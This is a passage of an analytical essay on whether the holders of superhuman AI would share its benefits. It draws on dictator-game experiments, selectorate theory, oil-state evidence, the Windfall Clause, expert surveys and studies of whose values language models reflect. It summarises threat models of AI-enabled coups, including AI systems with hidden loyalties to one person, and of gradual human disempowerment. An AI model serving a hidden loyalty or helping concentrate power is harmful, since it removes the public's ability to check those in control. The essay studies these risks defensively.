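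### Doubts about measuring the future

The argument for a narrow target depends on theories of value that many people reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good, which they admit is a very substantive assumption. Someone might think that a world of great musicians and a world of great explorers are both excellent, with no fact about which is better. On that view, it may make no sense to ask what fraction of the best possible future either would achieve.

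The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further. It criticises *The Saturation View*, a later theory of MacAskill's that Forethought published in April 2026, for treating all possible experiences as a map that somebody could measure and score. According to the Cosmos Institute, people create value by working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, so no planner could have the map in advance. If that is true, it is a reason to leave people the power to live in different ways rather than aim at a target.

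On Moorhouse and MacAskill's view, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. They find this counterintuitive, and MacAskill says he is not arguing that anyone should abandon common sense. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Someone who controlled superhuman AI might well take such a gamble if they believed that few futures are near-best and trusted their ability to reach one, so everyone else would have good reason to want a veto.

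Moorhouse answered some of these doubts in 2026 in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He said that scoring futures as fractions of the best one can make a good future sound empty, when a world that scored 0.00001 might still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever known. He also thought the easygoing views were "not totally doomed". Someone might want only her own part of the universe to go well and the rest to be free of horrors, and she could perhaps get both through trade.

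Her case shows that the argument for dividing power does not depend on the target being narrow. The environmentalists and utilitarians gain from trade because they want different things, and they would gain even if both were easy to please. People who are easy to please take the fewest resources to satisfy, so Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving their views at least a small fraction of all resources.

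Some disagreements may be harder to settle. In the same thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who hope that very different successors will replace humanity. He thinks the two groups might be able to trade. A border between humans and successors could work if the successors stayed behind it, but the humans would have to rely on a promise from beings that might become much more powerful than them.

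### Aiming for a good position

Another participant in the thread questioned the picture of a great future as an island that a ship must find. If the ship will probably miss the island, the crew might do better to improve the ship and head for calmer waters. MacAskill had already moved partly towards this view. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes that society should aim for an intermediate state from which it can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society to a teenager who does not know what she wants to do with her life but can still get a good education.

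MacAskill contrasts this with two alternatives. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias look appalling to later generations, and there is no reason to expect ours to look any better. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, since it doesn't help decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can become wiser first.

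He suggests that some things would help a society whatever it wanted, as Rawls's primary goods help a person. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade. He would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and make these arrangements hard to overturn. The list is provisional, and stability is the hardest item to combine with divided power. Somebody would have to stop any group that tried to seize control, but nobody could bargain on equal terms with a single body strong enough to stop everyone else.

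## Would those in control share the benefits?

If one group becomes strong enough to stop everyone else, the rest of humanity will live only as well as that group lets them. The group would give up very little by sharing. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, it could keep all but one, and the one it gave away would contain more than ten stars for each person alive. People would still have no say, but the gift would matter a great deal to anyone who is hungry or dying.

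*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that most people might end up all right even if governments, including some dictatorships, monopolised superhuman AI. Ordinary people could still use the AI, for example to find new medicines, as long as a central controller blocked requests for bioweapons. But a dictator would arrange this only if he wanted to, needed to, or was bound by an earlier promise.

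### The case for expecting generosity

Optimists point out that the ruler only has to wish other people slightly more good than harm for others to benefit, because he can tell the AI to improve their lives with little effort. Most people seem to meet that standard. They look after their children and pets, and nearly all give something to a stranger at some point in their lives.

Many rulers have nevertheless been brutal. Optimists reply that superhuman AI would remove the reasons these rulers had for brutality. Some were afraid, because a king who lost his throne was often killed. Some wanted things that only other people's land or labour could supply. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, had his agents terrorise the Congolese into collecting rubber. Others acted on false reports. In 1959 the Soviet party chief in Ryazan, Alexei Larionov, promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its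 meat deliveries within a year. He managed it partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock. Production collapsed the next year, and he killed himself. An honest AI would have warned Khrushchev at the start.

On this view, the struggle for power corrupts people, and power that nobody can take away should have the opposite effect. The ruler would have centuries to listen to his critics and ask a truthful AI whether they were right, and most people would find it hard to hold a grudge for that long. He would also probably rather be a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

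This is partly right, but it leaves too much cruelty unexplained. Leopold was in no danger from the Congolese, and he spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments. A ruler who could have anything might also lose interest in people as they are and design creatures he liked better. If he had strong religious or political convictions, he might share everything and then try to convert everyone.

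The AI adviser is another weak point, because the ruler chooses it and rulers have usually preferred advisers who agree with them. Even an honest AI might answer only the questions the ruler asked. If a three-year-old controlled such an AI, and his mind matured only if he requested it, he might grow up to be wise and kind, but that would depend on what he happened to ask for first. An adult with unlimited power who never has to do anything difficult is in a less extreme version of the same position.

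Even defenders of the optimistic view put the chance of a truly horrible ruler between 1% and 10%. Most would not choose to have a single ruler, but they think one would be less dangerous than giving everybody an AI that could invent new weapons. Their argument also depends on the ruler having no serious rivals. If several people each controlled a superhuman AI, whoever spent the least on the public would have the most left for weapons and factories.

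### Experiments on power and generosity

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this argument on a very small scale. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game from 129 papers. On average, people gave away 28%. If a ruler gave even a thousandth of that proportion, everyone could be rich. But 36% of players gave nothing, and humanity would depend on one particular ruler, who might do the same.

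How generous people look in an experiment depends on the choices they are given. In experiments that John List published in 2007, both players received $5, and one of them got another $5 to divide. Of 24 people who could only give, 17 gave something. Among people who could also take $1 from the other player, 16 of 46 gave something, and among those who could take all $5, only 5 of 50 did. Nicholas Bardsley independently found the same pattern. Someone who controlled superhuman AI would always be able to take from others as well as give.

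Samuel Bendahan and colleagues varied power more directly in 2015. Leaders in their experiments divided money between themselves and their followers, and could increase their own pay while shrinking the total. In the first study, of 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more freedom to decide. In the second, of 240, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. These results are the most worrying of the experiments, though both studies come from one team.

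Evidence that wealth makes people mean has held up badly. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among 115 people playing a dictator game, those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder gave more. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer and colleagues mostly found the reverse in large surveys from several countries, with higher-class people more likely to donate and volunteer. When researchers in a Dutch city deliberately misdelivered about 360 envelopes, rich households returned more of them than poor ones did, apparently because they were under less financial pressure. This supports the claim that comfort makes kindness easier. But the rich people in these studies were subject to the law, so the findings may not apply to an absolute ruler.

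Other experiments test whether people want to know how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Of 19 people, 14 chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the stranger's payments from 32 other people, who could see them for free by clicking a button, and 14 never clicked. A 2023 meta-analysis of 22 papers on similar choices, with more than 6,500 participants, found that 40% avoided learning how their decisions affected others. People were about 16 percentage points more likely to be generous when they couldn't avoid knowing. A truthful AI could therefore make a ruler more generous, but many rulers might choose not to ask it how their decisions affect others.

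The players in the laboratory games usually had little at stake, held their power for about an hour at most, and knew they were in a study. The experiments support the modest conclusion that most people share something when sharing is the obvious thing to do, and that a large minority will avoid sharing if they can do so without feeling bad.

### Why rulers have needed their subjects

Most rulers, whatever their character, have had practical reasons to share. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out these reasons in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), in what is known as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader must keep to stay in office.

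Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. He can pay it to the members of his coalition, or build clinics and roads that are worth $500 a year to each person in the country. If the coalition has a thousand members, each could receive $1 million in cash, so they would much prefer the cash. If it has ten million, each would receive only $100, so they would prefer the clinics and roads. With two million members, either option is worth $500 to each of them. The ruler does best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, the group of people who could become members, because his supporters know he could easily replace them and will settle for less.

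Leopold is a good test case because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, laws restrained him and he needed a parliament, which all adult men helped to elect from 1893. To rule the Congo, he needed only officers and agents.

If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the winning coalition could shrink to a handful of people, or to nobody. Selectorate theory explains what leaders must spend to stay in power, so it predicts little about a ruler who doesn't have to spend anything. Such a ruler could use all the money for clinics or for personal luxuries. The theory therefore shows that AI could remove the main reason rulers have had for sharing, but not that rulers would stop sharing. The evidence for the theory is also disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that many of the original statistical results disappeared once they controlled for democracy in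 the usual way.

Kulveit and colleagues make a historical version of the same argument in their paper on gradual disempowerment. States built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers and taxpayers. Even autocracies had these needs, and the paper suggests that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

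Soldiers and police may also be unwilling to act against the people they come from. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The government had assembled a large force to stop them, but nobody gave or carried out an order to shoot, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. A government with automated police could rely on them to obey such an order.

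Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this point to seizures of power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a head of state, a general or a company leader seize power without it. They are particularly concerned about AI systems loyal to one person, loyalties hidden from outsiders, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend clear rules against AI helping with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several institutions that can watch one another.

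The optimists' argument from human nature is also weaker if the group took control in a coup. Even if most people would share, someone who overthrows a government is probably more ruthless than most, and has already shown that he is willing to take what isn't his.

### What happened in countries with oil

Some governments get most of their money from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. According to the theory of the resource curse, such governments are less democratic and serve their people worse. In The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI will have the same effect on any powerful actor that replaces workers with it. They argue that a company or government that earns its income from machines will stop educating and paying people because it gets no return from doing so.

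Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. In his book on the subject, he calculated that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

A correlation like this could be misleading. Weak institutions may make a country autocratic and also leave it dependent on oil because no other industry survives there, in which case oil did not cause the autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used data going back to 1800 to follow the same countries over long periods. According to a summary by Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, they concluded that resource extraction does not make democracy less likely.

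Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, went back to the same data and found that this might be true of the years before the 1970s, but that there was a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. They explain the change by who received the money. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured it. If they are right, oil income makes a ruler less dependent on his people when he控 controls it himself. By analogy, AI profits that went to private companies would do more to make the companies independent of the public than to make the government so.

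*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy worldwide, but that the link varies considerably between regions and institutions.

| Country | What the ruler or government did with oil money |
|---|---|
| Norway | Saved it in a public fund worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $350,000 per resident |
| Equatorial Guinea | Kept most of it within a small elite; a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the people in poverty |
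| Qatar | Gave citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid state jobs, but nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who get much less |

Norway, the best example for optimists, shows that a democracy can stay generous after it becomes rich. When companies struck oil there in 1969, Norwegians had been electing their governments for decades, and those governments still needed their votes. Norway is therefore much weaker evidence that someone who already ruled alone would become generous. Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, is closer to that situation.

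Qatar's rulers collect no income tax on wages and could probably get by with far fewer citizens, yet they share a great deal with them. The paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks such cases when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. But the Gulf monarchies share with people they consider their own, and the migrants who build their cities have little claim to a share. Those who control superhuman AI could be equally generous to their own country or employees and leave out most of the world.

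The comparison with oil states may understate the danger. Their governments still needed human soldiers, officials and engineers, so they were never as independent as the holders of superhuman AI might be. Oil also runs out, and its price falls. On the other hand, no oil state has ever been rich enough to make everyone on Earth comfortable using a fraction of one year's income.

*Token Taxes* concludes that legislatures should tax the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters can insist on the tax now. Whether the tax would help later is less clear, because a government funded by AI taxes would depend less on its citizens for revenue, which is the problem described in the theory of the resource curse. The tax would help most if the law sent the money directly to people instead of through the government's budget.

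### Losing influence without a tyrant

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures serve human beings reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A café sells coffee to a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP.

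AI could undo this through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. Companies that replace their managers with AI outcompete those that don't. Parents and employers stop paying for training in a job that machines may soon do, so people become worse at it and the machines take over sooner. Businesses use their growing profits to lobby for laws that favor them and to influence public opinion, which makes the trend harder for voters to reverse.

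Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever through shares, welfare or a basic income, but they direct less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art may be flourishing but who have little influence on the surrounding states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on.

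Relying on a generous ruler is a problem because competition might prevent her from sharing. A company head who wants to share might fall behind a rival that shares nothing and grows faster. Her board might then replace her, or her customers might leave. Her good character helps only if she is far enough ahead to share without losing her position, or if a law makes everyone share.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because people would have years to notice falling wages and vote for something different, and earlier generations responded to industrialisation with trade unions and pensions. But those movements worked partly because employers needed the strikers, so new ones would have to succeed while employers still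 need workers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this gradual loss of power.

### The Windfall Clause

A promise to share profits is most useful when a company makes it before knowing whether it will have to pay. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies bind themselves early to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The share rises with profits as a proportion of world output, much as income tax rates rise with income. On the paper's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that.

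Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

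The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Divided among ten billion people, that comes to about $49 each per year, which would help people in a poor village but would not make anyone rich. Under the same schedule, a company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about $58 trillion, or $5,800 per person, and would keep $76 trillion. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns even 1% of world GDP, so the higher rates have never been relevant.

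O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company could legally agree to such a gift, even though they must act in the company's interests, because courts judge a commitment by what it was likely to cost at the time. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, after a valuation earlier that year had put the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

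Critics might prefer an ordinary tax, which O'Keefe and colleagues agree could be better. But the clause needs only the consent of a few companies, and it could pay people in countries that cannot tax those companies. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would find loopholes. One possible loophole is for a company to spend all its income on more computers and so report no profit. Holders who used their AI to build things for themselves, rather than to sell, might never have any profit to report. Above all, the clause is a contract, which binds a company only as long as a court can enforce it.

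### What has happened to earlier promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the caps. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. It also kept the power to appoint the board.

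Whether the public lost by this change depends on how much OpenAI becomes worth. Suppose investors' capped returns would have totaled $1 trillion. If the company is never worth more than $500 billion, the old arrangement might have left the nonprofit with nothing, and the new one is far better. If the company is one day worth $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the old arrangement, while its 26% stake would be worth $26 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares add. So the change helps the public unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for and the one in which the public loses most. OpenAI made the change when it needed investors, well before it had superhuman AI.

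Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That pledge was about safety, but competition would put the same pressure on a promise to share wealth. But in August 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. It is too early to tell whether they will, and they would choose the causes.

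In September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. These measures could make it harder for one person to misuse an AI in secret, but no court can enforce them, and they would not give anyone a share of the profits.

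Governments have long promised to share with strangers. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which as a group they have never met. In 2024 they gave 0.33%, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached 0.7%. This record doesn't fully support either side. Most rich countries gave something every year without being forced to, which is roughly what optimists expect of a ruler. But they gave less than half of what they had agreed was right, though giving the rest would have cost them very little.

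Alaska shows that even an established payment can shrink. Since 1982 the state has sent nearly every resident an annual dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and two years later his successor won on a promise of full dividends.

### What experts expect

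For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. One of the risks was that AI would concentrate power and distribute its benefits unfairly.

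The experts rated the expected severity of concentrated power at 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks, at 3.49. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). They thought practical, affordable countermeasures would reduce it to 11%. For competition between AI developers, they thought such measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%. One expert called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included concentrated power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

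These numbers show that the worry is not fringe, but they are little help in judging whether a ruler would share. The survey put power and unfair distribution into a single category, so its results don't distinguish experts who feared a dictator from those who feared inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean a global collapse of democracy, but also a loss of $100 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of annual world output. Experts gave these probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so the 18% comes from fewer than 272 people.

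### What evidence would settle it

People can't give someone absolute power as an experiment and then take it back if the result is bad. But they could learn a lot before anyone has that much power.

Researchers could test the claim about honest advisers with existing AI systems. They might give several hundred people control of a real fund for a year, along with an AI adviser. Participants could take from others as well as give, and could consult the adviser, ignore it or tell it to stop raising awkward subjects. If most people kept the honest adviser and shared more as the months passed, the optimistic view would gain its first direct support. If they silenced the adviser, or became less generous once they felt secure, that would be evidence against the view. Researchers could also usefully run the experiment on people who had competed hard for the position, since randomly chosen volunteers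 are a poor guide to those who end up in power.

The oil price shock of 1973 suddenly made several countries dependent on oil money for reasons that had little to do with their own politics. *Refining the Oil Curse* uses the shock to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the institutions those countries already had. Researchers could study AI revenue in a similar way. If it rises sharply in some countries because of where companies happened to build data centres, researchers could check whether their governments keep spending as much on schools and health as those of similar countries without the windfall.

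Companies can already give evidence that they would share by signing a commitment like the Windfall Clause, enforceable by a court they don't control and with profit defined to include what they build for their own use. By the end of 2025, no leading AI company had publicly done so. A company that expects to share has little to lose by signing. If it refuses while the cost is still hypothetical, outsiders have reason to doubt that it would share after making large profits.

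## How much does it matter whose values guide the AI?

Even a generous ruler has to decide what other people need and which risks to take on their behalf. If the people who control superhuman AI would make these decisions much as everyone else would, it matters less that nobody chose them. Surveys give a rough idea of how much their views differ from everyone else's, but nearly all of these surveys cover AI experts in general, and very few include anyone who might control superhuman AI.

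### AI experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The adults came from a nationally representative panel. The experts had presented or published work at at least one of 21 AI conferences, and their results describe only the experts who replied.

| View | Experts | Public |
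|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

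The two groups share several worries and are equally keen to have more control. They differ most over whether AI will benefit them personally, with a gap of 52 points, compared with 39 points on whether it will benefit the country. Both groups may be right about themselves. AI experts have skills that companies pay for, while a translator may get only a new competitor. Giving the translator more information about AI would not close this gap, because it comes from a difference in interests.

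The gender balance among experts explains only a small part of the gap between their views and the public's. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, still almost three times the public's. Race might matter too, but too few Black and Hispanic experts replied for McClain and colleagues to report their views separately.

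AI researchers may also have different values from other people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI researchers are much wealthier than most of the world, and cites a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues which found that prominent machine-learning papers express technical performance far more than any other value. But this is weak evidence about what researchers care about, because a paper about a faster algorithm will talk about speed whatever else its authors value.

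Americans have not become more optimistic about AI since 2024. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that although the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and February 2026, more people still expected AI to affect them badly than well.

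### Surveys from other countries

The same pattern appears outside the United States. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries with official polling of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. More than a third of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives at all, a view held by fewer than 1% of the researchers. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms.

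In Germany, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risks less weight relative to benefits when judging a scenario overall. This difference in weighting matters a great deal for superhuman AI, because one of the first decisions its holders make is how much danger everyone should accept for the benefits. Two people could agree on the chances that a new system will cure cancer and that it will cause a disaster, and still disagree about whether to switch it on.

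Self-interest may contribute to such gaps, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for them. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 31% of 76 AI practitioners would let companies train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. They suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, since easy access to data helps their careers. Their sample was small and mostly European, and they recruited it partly through university mailing lists and Reddit. If self-interest were the main reason, company researchers should be much more permissive than academics. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers a similar question, 43% of those in industry and 47% of those in universities wanted companies to get explicit permission.

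Americans' views on AI are a poor guide to what the rest of the world thinks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In Nigeria, Mexico and India, more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans expected the opposite. An optimistic AI researcher in California may therefore agree more with people in Lagos than with her neighbours. In Singapore, 81% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, so putting officials in charge would reassure many Singaporeans but alarm many Americans.

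### Why experts are a poor guide to the holders

More than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while an academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

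The leaders of AI companies may worry more than the average researcher about the worst outcomes. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The small group controlling AI could therefore differ from both the public and other experts, sometimes by being more careful.

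There is little direct evidence about the values of the people who would control superhuman AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers and American adults held similar views on whether AI systems could have experiences, but it recommended surveying the developers of frontier systems separately. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) comes closer to studying the people who would be in control, comparing 330 Americans with 100 people *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. Billionaires and people who work in Silicon Valley tended to agree less with the public than other influential people did. However, the people on *Time*'s list are public figures, who choose carefully what they say about AI.

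Political donations are harder to fake because they cost money. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to an allied fund. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Many seem to have gone to candidates who want stricter rules for AI.

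This suggests that some people in AI companies will pay for rules that would restrict their own employer. It is less clear how many, since donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which means there were about 70 of them at most. Strict rules can also protect a rich company from smaller rivals that can't afford to follow them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has donated to a much larger fund on the other side. Since leaders of rival companies disagree this much, it may matter a good deal which company builds superhuman AI first.

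### What people value around the world

The surveys so far concern opinions about AI, which may change within a few years. The deeper moral values of whoever controls the AI could affect the future for much longer, so it matters how widely people share those values.

People in different societies share many basic values. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people considered the behaviour good. But a society that values both loyalty to family and fair treatment of strangers still has to decide whether an official may give his nephew a job. The records can't show that people everywhere would decide this the same way.

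In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers in 233 countries and territories whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, and collected nearly 40 million decisions. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries, including Japan and China. The volunteers were disproportionately young men with internet access, so the experiment may have missed larger differences.

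These differences do not seem to be fading as the world gets richer and better connected. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024) used surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression. The share of Australians who thought it important to teach children obedience fell from about 39% in the earliest surveys to about 18% in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from about 32% to about 49%.

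None of these people had unlimited time to reflect or a superhuman AI to correct their mistakes, so the evidence can't settle whether careful thinkers would converge. But it shows that holders who simply relied on the values they grew up with would please some countries much more than others, especially if they decided how everyone's children should grow up.

### Whose values today's models resemble

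Companies already choose values for their models, though with far less power than the holders might have. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, including many on which they have no strong views. If so, a developer could change society through the values it gives its model, without overruling anyone.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023). The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Companies tune their models using people's ratings of the answers, and this tuning moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid Americans. Widows and people over 65 were among those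 whose views the models matched worst.

Across countries, the models' answers lean towards Western views. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the model's answer closer to the views of that language's speakers. *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT models with survey answers from 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70).

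Users can correct some of this. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) told five of OpenAI's models to answer as someone from a particular country. With the newer models, this brought the answers closer to the country's real values for 71% to 81% of countries. But users have to know that the model leans one way and bother to ask, and many people who take its advice on a family quarrel will do neither.

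People on the left and right may disagree with each other less about what AI should prioritise than either disagrees with an AI developer. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) measured how 23 frontier models weight safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and compared this with the weights people would like a model to use. The five weights add up to 1. Only the weight on equity varied much with politics, falling on average by 0.012 with each step from very progressive to very conservative, or about 0.05 over the whole scale. GPT-5 gave safety a weight of 0.39 and autonomy a weight of 0. However, two people who both want equity may mean quite different things by it.

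All these measurements depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models often give different answers to political questions when they can write freely instead of choosing from a list. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if it ran a hospital.

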